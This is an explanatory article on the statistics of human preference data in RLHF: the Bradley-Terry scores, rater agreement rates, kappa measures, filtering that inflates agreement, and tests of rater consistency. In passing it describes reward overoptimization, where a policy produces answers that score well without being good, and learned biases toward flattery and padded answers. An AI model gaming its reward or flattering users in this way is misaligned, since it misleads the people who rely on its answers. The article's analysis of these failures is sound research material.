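# How rater disagreement, label noise and the number of comparisons limit what human feedback can teach an AI model

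## How human comparisons become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because nobody can write a formula that scores an answer for clarity or tact, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The people who make these judgements are raters (many papers call them annotators or labelers). A comparison is one rater's judgement of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers use a large set of comparisons in place of a scoring formula.

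Human comparisons are an imperfect training signal. Raters often disagree, some of the choices they record are mistakes, and a choice between two answers conveys very little information. How much each problem matters depends on where it enters the training process.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the standard process in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on example answers that people wrote, which teaches it to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a score that reflects what raters prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores. Researchers call the language model at this stage the policy, meaning a distribution over the possible answers to each prompt.

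### From two answers to a label

Liu and colleagues illustrate the process with a real pair from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on many language models' answers. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that Cyril Ramaphosa was president as of its last update, but that political positions can change and it is good to check a current source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

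The training data then record the prompt, the two answers and which answer the rater preferred, but not the rater's reasons. GPT-4's answer was correct, but it was also much longer and more cautious, so the label is consistent with a preference for correctness, length or caution. Separating correctness from length requires other pairs, including some in which the shorter answer is correct.

Many rating interfaces let raters show how strongly they prefer one answer to another. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale without a tie that Anthropic used in its early work on Claude. Anthropic, like others, still reduced the grade to a winner and a loser before training the reward model, which discarded the strength of the preference along with the rater's reasons. Lambert also points out that the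 winner need not be a good answer. If two answers both name the wrong president, a rater can still prefer the one that advises checking, and that label can still be used in training.

Developers prefer not to collect pairs like this one, whose answers come from two unrelated models. Phrasing differs between models, and Lambert reports that comparisons work best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one.

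### From labels to scores

A reward model usually starts as a language model. Developers replace the output layer, which predicts the next word, with one that produces a single number. As *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe, only the number at the end of the answer counts as the score.

The labels contain no scores, however, so developers need an assumption that connects scores to choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the log-odds of preferring one answer equal the difference between the two answers' scores. With r(A) and r(B) for the scores and d = r(A) − r(B) for the difference:

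P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.4 and the Zuma answer 0.4. (These scores are invented, and a trained reward model would probably leave a larger gap between a correct answer and a plain factual error.) The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or a 73% chance that a rater prefers the Ramaphosa answer. A difference of 0 would give 50%, 2 would give 88% and 3 would give 95%. Adding 100 to both scores changes none of these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

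Training then searches for scores that make the recorded choices probable. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is:

loss = −ln P(a rater prefers the labelled winner)

When the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer a 73% chance of winning, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks that answer and 1.31 if the rater picks the Zuma answer. Each label shifts the score difference in its own favor, with a strength equal to one minus the probability that the reward model gave to that label. A vote for the Ramaphosa answer therefore widens the gap with a strength of 0.27, and a vote for the Zuma answer narrows it with a strength of 0.73. If 73 raters in 100 vote for the Ramaphosa answer, these effects cancel and the gap settles at 1. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a work on image generators that covers the same loss, explains that, in general, training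 adjusts the predicted win probabilities until they match the human win rates in the data.

Disagreement between raters thus becomes a small gap between scores, but very different situations can produce the same fitted gap of 1. All hundred raters may have found the choice close and wavered. Or 73 of them may always pick the Ramaphosa answer, while the other 27 dislike long answers and always pick the other one. Or everyone may have preferred the Ramaphosa answer, but many clicked carelessly. As Liu and colleagues note, the formula assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism, which real groups of raters do not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) seems right to treat the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, useful because it yields a simple loss.

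### From scores to behaviour

In the last stage, developers train the policy to raise its average score minus a penalty for differing from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, multiplied by a strength τ that the developers choose. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an estimate, and a policy that moves too far from the starting model tends to produce answers that score well without being good (overoptimization). The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization, samples answers from the policy, scores them and shifts probability towards the better-scoring ones in small steps.

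The ideal end point of this stage has a simple form, which Liu and colleagues derive:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score / τ)

If the starting model in the example was equally likely to give either answer about the South African president, then with τ = 1 the trained policy gives the Ramaphosa answer 73% of the time, matching the raters. With τ = 0.5 the figure is 88%. With τ = 0.1 the odds are about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the Ramaphosa answer, although the reward model still predicts that 27% of raters would choose the Zuma answer. Real training only approximates this end point, but a weak penalty still makes the policy favour the majority's answer far more strongly than the raters did. That is welcome when the minority is wrong, as here, but less obviously so when the minority has different preferences.

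Direct preference optimization trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It scores each answer by the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under the original model, and uses these scores in the Bradley-Terry loss. This is simpler to run, but it still assumes that one score per answer explains the raters' choices.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

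People discussing noisy feedback often confuse four separate quantities, each with its own limits: how much raters agree, how well a reward model predicts their choices, how much a model can learn from their labels, and how well the finished model behaves.

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two independently chosen raters pick the same answer. Researchers can measure it before training a model. Reward-model accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the labelled winner higher. If a label is wrong and the model is right, the model is still marked wrong.

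Information needs a unit. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. When one answer is likelier than the other, hearing it settles less, and the average falls below one bit. For a question whose answers have probabilities p and 1 − p, the average is:

information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

At 73% this comes to 0.84 of a bit, and at 99% to 0.08. A comparison that records only a winner can carry at most one bit. If a rater chooses by flipping a coin, each comparison carries a full bit because the choice is completely unpredictable, but it contains no information about the answers.

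The precision of the final policy is how closely the trained model does what its developers wanted. The developers have no formula for calculating this, because the dataset doesn't record what they wanted, so they have to test the model's behaviour.

The contrast is easier to see in an example in which every pair has a true score difference of 1 and raters choose independently with the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry model implies.

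| Quantity | What it sets side by side | Value when every score difference is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Two raters' choices on the same pair | 61% (0.73² + 0.27²) |
| Reward-model accuracy | The reward model's ranking and a rater's choice | 73% at best |
| Information in the labels | A rater's choice and what one could have guessed beforehand | 0.84 bit per label at most |
| Precision of the policy | The model's behaviour and the developers' wishes | Not determined by the score difference |

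A low figure in one row need not mean a low figure in another. Even at an agreement rate of 61%, if a hundred raters judged one of these pairs, the majority would almost certainly pick the better answer, and the vote would estimate that answer's win rate to within about nine percentage points. A reward model trained on enough such votes could learn nearly correct scores and still match a single new rater only 73% of the time.

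Raters can agree almost perfectly because the comparisons are easy, and easy comparisons teach a reward model little. If most pairs in a dataset were as easy as choosing between an answer that names the correct president and one that names the wrong one, raters would agree and a reward model would predict their choices well, but most of the labels would be predictable in advance. Liu and colleagues make the same point using Fisher information, a statistical measure of how much an observation narrows down an unknown quantity. By this measure, comparisons with nearly certain outcomes contribute little to the estimate of the reward model.

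The policy can also go wrong while the agreement rate and the reward model's accuracy look excellent. If raters consistently favour longer answers, they will agree with one another, the reward model will learn to predict their choices accurately, and the policy will pad its answers. Lambert lists wordiness among the known biases in preference data, along with flattery of the user and undue weight on an answer's opening words. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" for this reason. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends judging a reward model on its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration (whether answers with a predicted 73% chance of winning do win 73% of the time) and the downstream behaviour that results.

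A small amount of information can sometimes be enough to produce a precise policy. One of Lambert's examples is a prompt that asks for a description of the ocean entirely in lower case. A language model that can already write in lower case may need few labels to learn to do so on request. It would plausibly need many more to learn when a worried user wants reassurance and when they want blunt facts.

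### Where human comparisons stand in 2026

Human comparisons were central to the training method that OpenAI published in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers now also use labels written by other AI models and rewards based on checks that a program can run, such as whether a sum is right or code passes its tests. These checks need no human rater. The newsletter Interconnects, drawing on reports about the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and MiMo-V2-Flash, describes methods in which developers train separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then distil them into a single model.

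A program can check the name in an answer to the question about the South African president. Whether a user wants the added advice to consult a current source is a matter of taste, so a developer needs a person, or an AI model that imitates one, to judge it. Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer. On that account, developers have come to rely less on human comparisons mainly for tasks that have right answers.

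Cost also discourages developers from using human preference data. Lambert estimates that a small contract costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks, and expects buyers to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. Many new teams skip human data and use AI-written labels or someone else's reward model. Lambert reports that developers who still pay people now spend much of that money on prompt writing and on tasks at the limit of what models can do. Human comparisons are also still in demand for evaluation. Arena, which began as a public website where users vote between two models' answers, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026.

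People outside the companies don't know what share of the leading models' preference labels comes from humans, so confident claims that human feedback is obsolete, or still decisive, are based on guesswork. According to Lambert, no open model as of 2026 comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it, though in his lecture he says "very few" do. Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets come closest. OpenAI published its instructions to the InstructGPT raters but later deleted them.

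*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose. Of its 100 indicators, 34 concern the resources behind a model, including the sources of new human-made data, the instructions that workers received, and their pay and location. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of those 34 points, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. IBM earned all 34, so disclosure is possible. The score is an indirect guide to disclosure about preference data because the indicators also cover matters such as energy use, but a developer with 3 points or fewer can have disclosed little about its raters. Even a perfect score would not reveal how noisy the labels were, because none of the 34 indicators covers how often raters agreed.

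So far, the law has not made developers publish rater agreement rates. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. A California law in force since January 2026 requires a "high-level summary" that includes the number of data points and the types of labels (Mondaq, *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*). A developer could comply fully with that law without reporting an agreement rate. Anyone who wants these rates has to look in public datasets and in research papers where developers chose to report them.

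## Measuring how far raters agree

To measure agreement, a developer has at least two people judge the same pairs of answers without seeing each other's choices. Ordinary data collection produces few pairs with more than one label, because labeling a pair again costs as much as labeling a new one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts and usually bought one label per comparison. To check agreement, it drew about 10–20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool.

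The shared pairs should be a random sample of the training pairs, because raters agree less on harder pairs. OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same trained model, and on about 80% of the easiest, between a model's summary and a human one. Independent judgment matters even more, because the researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other.

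The sample also has to be large enough to estimate agreement precisely. If two raters judge each of n pairs and agree on a share a of them, the margin of error is about 2√(a(1 − a)/n). At 72% agreement, the margin is about nine percentage points for 100 pairs and just under three for 1,000.

When three or more raters judge each comparison, the agreement rate is averaged over every possible pair of raters. If two of three raters pick the same answer, one of the three rater pairs agrees, so that comparison scores one third. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, and all three agreed on 57.8% of them. If the rest had all split two to one, the agreement rate would be 0.578 + 0.422/3, or 71.9%, compared with the published rate of 71.4%.

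Showing some pairs to the same rater twice is also useful, because it measures how consistent raters are with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They repeated 73.9% of their choices when they had first rated the preferred answer "much better", but only 58.6% when they had rated it "slightly better". The sample is small (the margin of error on the 68% is about eleven points), but if people repeat their own choices only about two-thirds of the time, we shouldn't expect two different people to agree 95% of the time.

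### Deciding how ties count

Many interfaces let raters declare a tie, and the rule for counting ties can move the agreement rate more than the raters do. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs, with these invented results:

| | Second rater: A | Second rater: tie | Second rater: B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: A | 28 | 7 | 5 | 40 |
| First rater: tie | 7 | 6 | 7 | 20 |
| First rater: B | 5 | 7 | 28 | 40 |
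| Total | 40 | 20 | 40 | 100 |

If a tie counts as an answer like any other, the raters agree on 28 + 6 + 28 = 62 pairs, or 62%. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a comparison of openly available training datasets, instead gave half a point when exactly one rater declared a tie. The table has 28 such pairs, which add 14 points and bring the rate to 76%. OpenAI's summarization team left out comparisons in which either rater was indifferent, which here leaves 66 pairs with 56 agreements, or 85%. The most generous rule treats a tie as compatible with any answer, so only the ten conflicts count as disagreements and the rate is 90%.

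The same effect appears in real data. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) reports on 33 raters from a graduate computer science course who judged 720 pairs from Anthropic's public preference data, with two raters per pair. The raters agreed on 59% of pairs when a tie counted as a separate answer, and on 81% when a tie counted as agreeing with either choice.

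Raters also differ in how readily they declare a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a paper on expert aesthetic judgements, annotators' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%. A developer who decides how to count ties after seeing the data can therefore manipulate the agreement rate, within limits, so the rule needs to be set in advance.

Nvidia removed the option of a tie from its HelpSteer preference ratings. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) made raters choose one of six steps, from "Response 1 is much better" (−3) to "Response 2 is much better" (3), with no zero. They wanted to stop raters from staying neutral and make them look harder for small differences. But a rater who sees no difference has to guess, and that guess looks the same in the data as a mild preference.

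### Correcting for chance

Two raters who choose between two answers at random agree half the time, so an agreement rate of 60% is closer to chance than it looks. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (a − e) / (1 − e)

Here a is the agreement rate and e is the rate that chance would produce if each rater kept the same overall habits but ignored the answers. For each option, multiply the share of comparisons in which the first rater chose it by the share in which the second rater did, then add up the products. In the table above, e = 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.36, and

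kappa = (0.62 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.41

Dropping the comparisons with ties changes kappa as well. The agreement rate becomes 0.85, e becomes 0.5 and kappa rises to 0.70.

When a developer shuffles the order in which answers appear and allows no ties, A and B each win about half the time. Then e is 0.5 and the formula becomes kappa = 2a − 1. The experts who compared research reports agreed 71.4% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.428. This matches the published value of Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters that calculates chance agreement from all raters' pooled choices. Papers often call such a value "moderate", following bands that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. The bands are conventions, and the 71.4% agreement rate describes the same data more plainly.

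Kappa can be zero or undefined when one answer is rare or absent, even if raters almost always agree. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when an AI assistant should act on a remembered preference, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but that is also the agreement expected by chance given how often each accepted, so kappa is 0. On another question, both annotators gave one identical answer all 400 times, and kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

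*PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle private information, has a less extreme case. Raters marked 16.5% of responses as leaving something out. Two raters agreed 75.8% of the time, yet the published kappa is only 0.120. The formula gives the same value, since e = 0.165² + 0.835² = 0.724 and (0.758 − 0.724) / (1 − 0.724) = 0.12. *PrivacyAlign* attributes the low kappa largely to how rare the label is, and suggests that the low value makes the labels look worse than they are.

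The 75.8% agreement rate seems to overstate how reliable the labels are, because most of it comes from responses where both raters found nothing missing. If raters each mark an omission in 16.5% of responses and disagree on 24.2%, both mark one in only about 4.4%. So when one rater marked an omission, a second rater agreed roughly a quarter of the time.

Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, a measure that depends less on how common each answer is. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered yes to one question in 11.8% of cases. For that question, kappa is 0.411 and AC1 is 0.846. By the same arithmetic as before, a second annotator confirmed a yes about half the time, but a reader who saw only the AC1 would be unlikely to guess this. For rare labels, it is safest to publish the raw agreement rate, kappa and the share of positive answers together.

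Average ratings can be reliable even when kappa is low, because kappa measures agreement on individual labels. For *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), three senior team leads each judged the same 450 comparisons, with "tie" and "both fail" among the options. Their kappa was only 0.142, although they had been responsible for putting the standards they were applying into practice. The paper points out that raters can disagree on individual prompts and still prefer the same model overall. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, averaging a panel's grades raised reliability from 0.571 for one annotator to 0.802, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

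### Giving partial credit on graded scales

On a six-step scale, two raters who choose "better" and "much better" disagree less than two who choose opposite ends. Quadratic-weighted kappa reflects this by penalizing each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared distance observed) / (average squared distance expected by chance)

If A is scored as −1, a tie as 0 and B as 1, the ten outright conflicts in the table above each have a squared distance of 4 and the 28 half-agreements each have a squared distance of 1. The observed average is therefore (10 × 4 + 28 × 1) / 100 = 0.68. By chance, the raters would pick opposite answers 32% of the time and exactly one would declare a tie another 32%, which gives an expected average of 0.32 × 4 + 0.32 × 1 = 1.60. Weighted kappa is 1 − 0.68/1.60, or 0.58, compared with 0.41 without weights.

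*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used this version because its raters graded each answer from 0 to 4, and confusing a 0 with a 4 is a worse error than confusing a 0 with a 1. Nvidia kept the measure when it moved from grades to comparisons, including in the larger dataset released with *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

For comparisons, weighted kappa can penalize two raters' disagreement equally whether or not they picked the same winner. On a scale from −3 to 3, ratings of −1 and 1 get the same penalty as ratings of −3 and −1, because both pairs are two points apart. But only the first pair disagrees about the winner, so only that pair gives contradictory labels to a reward model trained on winners and losers alone. A developer who plans to train this way should therefore publish the plain agreement rate on winners beside the weighted kappa.

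### The published figures

The companies that developed RLHF for language models reported the early figures on rater agreement. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that OpenAI's researchers and the raters it hired agreed on 44% of choices in a sentiment task and 38% in a summarization task. The raters were picking the best of several texts, so chance agreement was lower than the 50% expected with two. With four texts, for example, chance agreement is 25%, and a rate of 44% gives a kappa of 0.25.

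OpenAI blamed problems in its early summarization results partly on a mismatch between what researchers wanted and what raters rewarded. For its 2020 summarization project, it trained the raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. On one subset of comparisons, raters then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points).

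OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test to rank answers for InstructGPT, four to nine at a time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, while a separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed on 77.3%. The test was meant to find people sensitive to harmful content and to the preferences of different groups, so it would not necessarily have raised agreement.

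For the data behind *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic spot-checked its crowdworkers' writing and mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Its researchers later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers' on about 320 examples and found that they agreed about 63% of the time, which they called poor. They suspected the sample was unlucky, because their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

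MultiPref is a public dataset of 10,461 pairs, each with two judgements from crowdworkers and two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. Ties make up 26% of the judgements in the version that *ResponseRank* (2025) used. In *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues calculated a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref.

| Source | Who judged | Ties and filtering | Agreement |
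|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Two raters | Indifferent answers excluded | 72% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Screened raters; unscreened raters | Rankings of 4–9 answers | 72.6%; 77.3% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | A crowdworker and a researcher | Ties and weakest preferences excluded; no filtering by agreement | About 63% |
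| Zhang and colleagues, on MultiPref | Four raters | Ties allowed | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 helpfulness grades | Three to five raters | Before and after quality control; after final filter | Weighted kappa 0.465; 0.706; 0.791 |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference | Three to five raters | No ties; before and after two filters | Weighted kappa 0.489; 0.843; 0.878 |
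| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3-Preference | Three to five raters | No ties; after filtering | Weighted kappa 0.890 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Two raters | Ties allowed; before and after filtering | 59%, weighted kappa 0.40; 67%, 0.64 |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Three experts | All 5,651 pairs | 71.4%, Fleiss' kappa 0.428 |
| *PrivacyAlign*, preferences | Two to three raters on average | Retained annotations only | 78.1%, Cohen's kappa 0.606 |
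| *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, picks | A panel | Pairs of annotators on the same contest | 72.1%, Fleiss' kappa 0.421 |
| *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* | Three team leads | "Tie" and "both fail" allowed | Kappa 0.142 |

Most raw agreement rates between two individual raters were between 70% and 80% in 2020, and they still are in 2026. But the tasks have changed from summaries of Reddit posts to long research reports, and the raters from freelancers to specialists, so the similar rates don't show that rating is as hard as it was.

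Some figures compare a rater with a group. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction-following, collected four human judgements per pair and reports a leave-one-out agreement rate of 67.0%, which measures how often each rater agrees with the collective judgement of the others. Such figures tend to be higher than agreement between two individuals. If every rater independently picks the better answer 80% of the time, two raters agree on 68% of pairs, but one rater agrees with the majority of three others on 74%. OpenAI found a similar gain in its summarization data, where a single rater agreed with researchers 72% of the time and the majority of three raters agreed with them 77% of the time.

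*Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two experts on a MultiPref pair gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time, so the experts' majority preference depends on a tie-breaking rule for about half the dataset. Four of five such rules left the ranking of the six models in the dataset unchanged, and one rearranged it.

### How filtering raises agreement

The weighted kappas in the table range from 0.268 for MultiPref to 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference. Nvidia calculated the higher figure after removing many of the disagreements, so most of the gap does not come from differences in rater quality.

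For HelpSteer2, Nvidia engaged about 1,000 raters through the contractor Scale AI. Three raters graded each answer, and two more joined if the helpfulness grades differed by more than two points. In the first batches, the weighted kappa for helpfulness was 0.465. Nvidia and Scale AI then clarified the instructions for awkward cases, put each annotation through at least two human reviews, and removed raters whom they distrusted or who often disagreed with the others. Where five people had graded an answer, they kept the three grades closest to one another. Kappa rose to 0.706. They then dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which the remaining grades still differed by more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.791. In total, they excluded about half of all annotations.

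Clearer instructions probably made raters more consistent, but the rise from 0.465 to 0.706 also reflects the removal of dissenting grades, and the published numbers are not enough to separate the two effects.

The comparisons from the same project allow a cleaner test, because Wang and colleagues measured agreement on one set of judgements before and after filtering. Weighted kappa was 0.489 on the raw judgements. They then kept the three most similar ratings for each pair and dropped pairs on which those three still spread over more than two points. For example, ratings of −3, −1, 2 and 3 reduce to −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair would be dropped. This step removed 10% of pairs and raised kappa to 0.843. Next they averaged the three ratings, rounded to the nearest whole number and dropped every pair that came out at zero, such as −1, −1 and 1. This raised kappa to 0.878,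 nearly double its original value, without any rater changing a judgement.

Agreement measured after discarding dissenting votes can be perfect even when the labels contain no information about which answer is better. Suppose five raters ignore the answers and toss coins to choose between A and B. Any two of them agree half the time, and kappa is 0. But with five votes and two options, at least three votes always match. If the developer keeps only three matching votes for each comparison, the agreement rate rises to 100% and kappa rises to 1.

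Nvidia's rule would also fail to detect five raters who each rolled a die to pick a step on its own six-step scale. At least three of them would always land on the same side of the scale. Each side runs only from 1 to 3 (or −1 to −3), so the three closest ratings would never span more than two points, and the rule would never drop a pair. The ratings it kept would have a weighted kappa between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on how one chooses between equally close trios and whether the gap in the middle of the scale counts as one step or two.

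Nvidia's raters were clearly not choosing at random. Random ratings would have produced a raw kappa near 0 instead of 0.489, and with three ratings per pair, the limit on spread would have removed 72% of pairs instead of 10%. The kappa of 0.878 after filtering adds no further evidence. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues also kept the three most similar ratings and dropped pairs whose ratings were still widely spread. They credit this filtering, along with strict recruitment and quality control, for the kappa of 0.890. The raw figure was probably much lower, as it was for the earlier dataset.

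Zhang and colleagues put the high-disagreement samples back into HelpSteer2, derived preferences from the helpfulness grades and found a weighted kappa of 0.389. That figure is fairer to compare with MultiPref's 0.268, though the two datasets still differ in their scales and raters.

Filtering may still be sensible. A rating far from all the others may come from someone who misread the prompt, and removing it can improve the label. It may also come from someone who wanted something different. Agreement rises after filtering in either case, so the increase doesn't show which kind of rating was removed. Filtering also doesn't reliably help training. OpenAI's attempts to filter its summarization data generally made the reward model less accurate. To check whether the remaining labels are reliable, a developer can give a sample of those pairs to new raters and measure how often their choices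 match the labels. New raters would match the coin-tossers' labels half the time.

### What to report

Someone deciding whether to use a preference dataset needs to be able to tell a raw kappa of 0.49 from a filtered one of 0.88. A usable report of agreement therefore states:

- the agreement rate on winners and the kappa, with the type of kappa, any weights, and how often raters chose each option
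- whether raters could declare a tie, how many did, and how the calculation treated those comparisons
- how many people judged each pair, who they were, and whether the figure compares two individuals or an individual with a group
- how many pairs the figure covers, how the developer picked them, whether the judgements were independent, and the margin of error
- agreement before anyone removed anything and again after each filter, with the share of annotations and of pairs that each filter removed

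Releasing every individual judgement with an anonymous code for the rater is better still, because other people can then apply their own tie rule and undo the filtering. HelpSteer2 was first released with averaged grades and no rater codes. Zhang and colleagues could calculate their lower figure only because they had the individual annotations, which they then released. For PRISM, the source of the example about the South African president, no later release could make it possible to calculate agreement. As *Whose Gold?* notes, PRISM assigned one participant to each conversation, so no two people judged the same pair.

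## Finding out what the disagreement consists of

Some PRISM participants scored the same answer more than once. One typed "Hello", received the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) collected such cases in *Position* to argue that RLHF data often fail to record genuine preferences. When one person's scores for the same greeting vary by 90 points, a low agreement rate between two people is weak evidence that they want different things.

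Raters can disagree for at least five reasons. A rater may misread an answer or click the wrong button. A rater without a settled view may make up a judgement on the spot. The prompt or the rating criterion may be unclear. Raters may interpret a word such as "helpful" differently. Or they may understand the question in the same way but want different things, which is real disagreement. The remedy depends on the reason. A second look corrects a mistake and a clearer question removes an ambiguity, but neither changes what people value.

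### Asking the same rater again

The simplest test is to show raters some pairs a second time, after long enough that they have forgotten their first choice. A rater who picks answer A with probability p makes the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². Averaging this over raters, and comparing it with how often two different raters agree on the same pairs, gives:

repeat rate − agreement rate = 2 × (variance of p across raters)

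If every rater has the same p, raters disagree with themselves as often as with each other, so the repeat rate equals the agreement rate. If the repeat rate were 85% and the agreement rate 72%, 15 of the 28 points of disagreement would come from raters' own inconsistency and the other 13 from stable differences between raters. Raters who remember their first choice inflate the repeat rate, which makes stable differences seem to account for more of the disagreement than they do.

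The raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of their choices, which is no higher than the rate at which different people agree in many other datasets. The tasks differ too much to compare these rates directly. But if a developer found that raters agreed with their own earlier choices no more often than with each other on the same pairs, there would be little reason to think that the raters held different stable preferences.

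*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Its annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original. But agreement between annotators was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that can handle ordered scales and missing ratings) of 0.373 for overall similarity. Annotators who are consistent with themselves but disagree with each other are probably applying different standards. However, one point is a wide margin on a five-point scale, and these annotators rated similarity rather than preference.

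When raters judge the same pair of answers again after a delay, reversing the order shows who tends to pick whichever comes first. If a rater chooses the same answer both times, neither the delay nor the order explains the choice. A changed choice could be due to either, so some repeats should keep the original order to show how often choices change after the delay alone.

A repeat test cannot distinguish a slip from a judgement made up on the spot, because both lower the repeat rate. Items with an obvious answer, such as one where a response just echoes the prompt, help to tell them apart. Raters who get these items right but answer others inconsistently are more likely to lack a settled view than to be careless.

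Rewording the question is a more direct test for judgements that raters make up on the spot. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a well-known result that people choose differently when they read of a "90% survival rate" than when they read of a "10% mortality rate", which means the same. A rater without a settled view relies on whatever the wording brings to mind. The test requires repeating questions in the same words as a baseline, since a rater who answers at random will also seem sensitive to wording. It works only if the two versions ask the same thing.

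These checks are fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15–20 repeats per person. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 project. That many repeats would show how often raters as a group make the same choice twice, to within about four percentage points. Each person's share is too small to judge them individually, since 20 repeats leave a margin of error of about 20 points for a rater who makes the same choice 70% of the time.

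### When raters answer different questions

Consistency tests miss a rater who misunderstands the question in the same way every time. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server's qualities in the first person, and the other displayed a command line and waited for input. Both readings of the prompt are reasonable. To test whether an unclear prompt caused raters to disagree, a developer can add the missing detail and give the pair to new raters. This test is limited because both responses were written for the original prompt, so the clearer version may simply make one of them wrong.

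A vague criterion causes the same problem across a whole dataset. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and easy to act on to a third. Survey researchers look for such differences using differential item functioning analysis, in which they match people from two groups who give similar ratings overall, then check whether they diverge on a particular item. This can show that an item works differently for the two groups, but not whether they interpret it differently or hold different values.

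Defining a word such as "helpful" and asking raters again can partly separate differences in how they read it from differences in what they value. If the disagreement disappears once "helpful" means "the user could act on this today", raters had probably been reading the word differently. But raters with different values may also follow the definition because their job requires it, so it helps to ask them separately which answer they would want for themselves.

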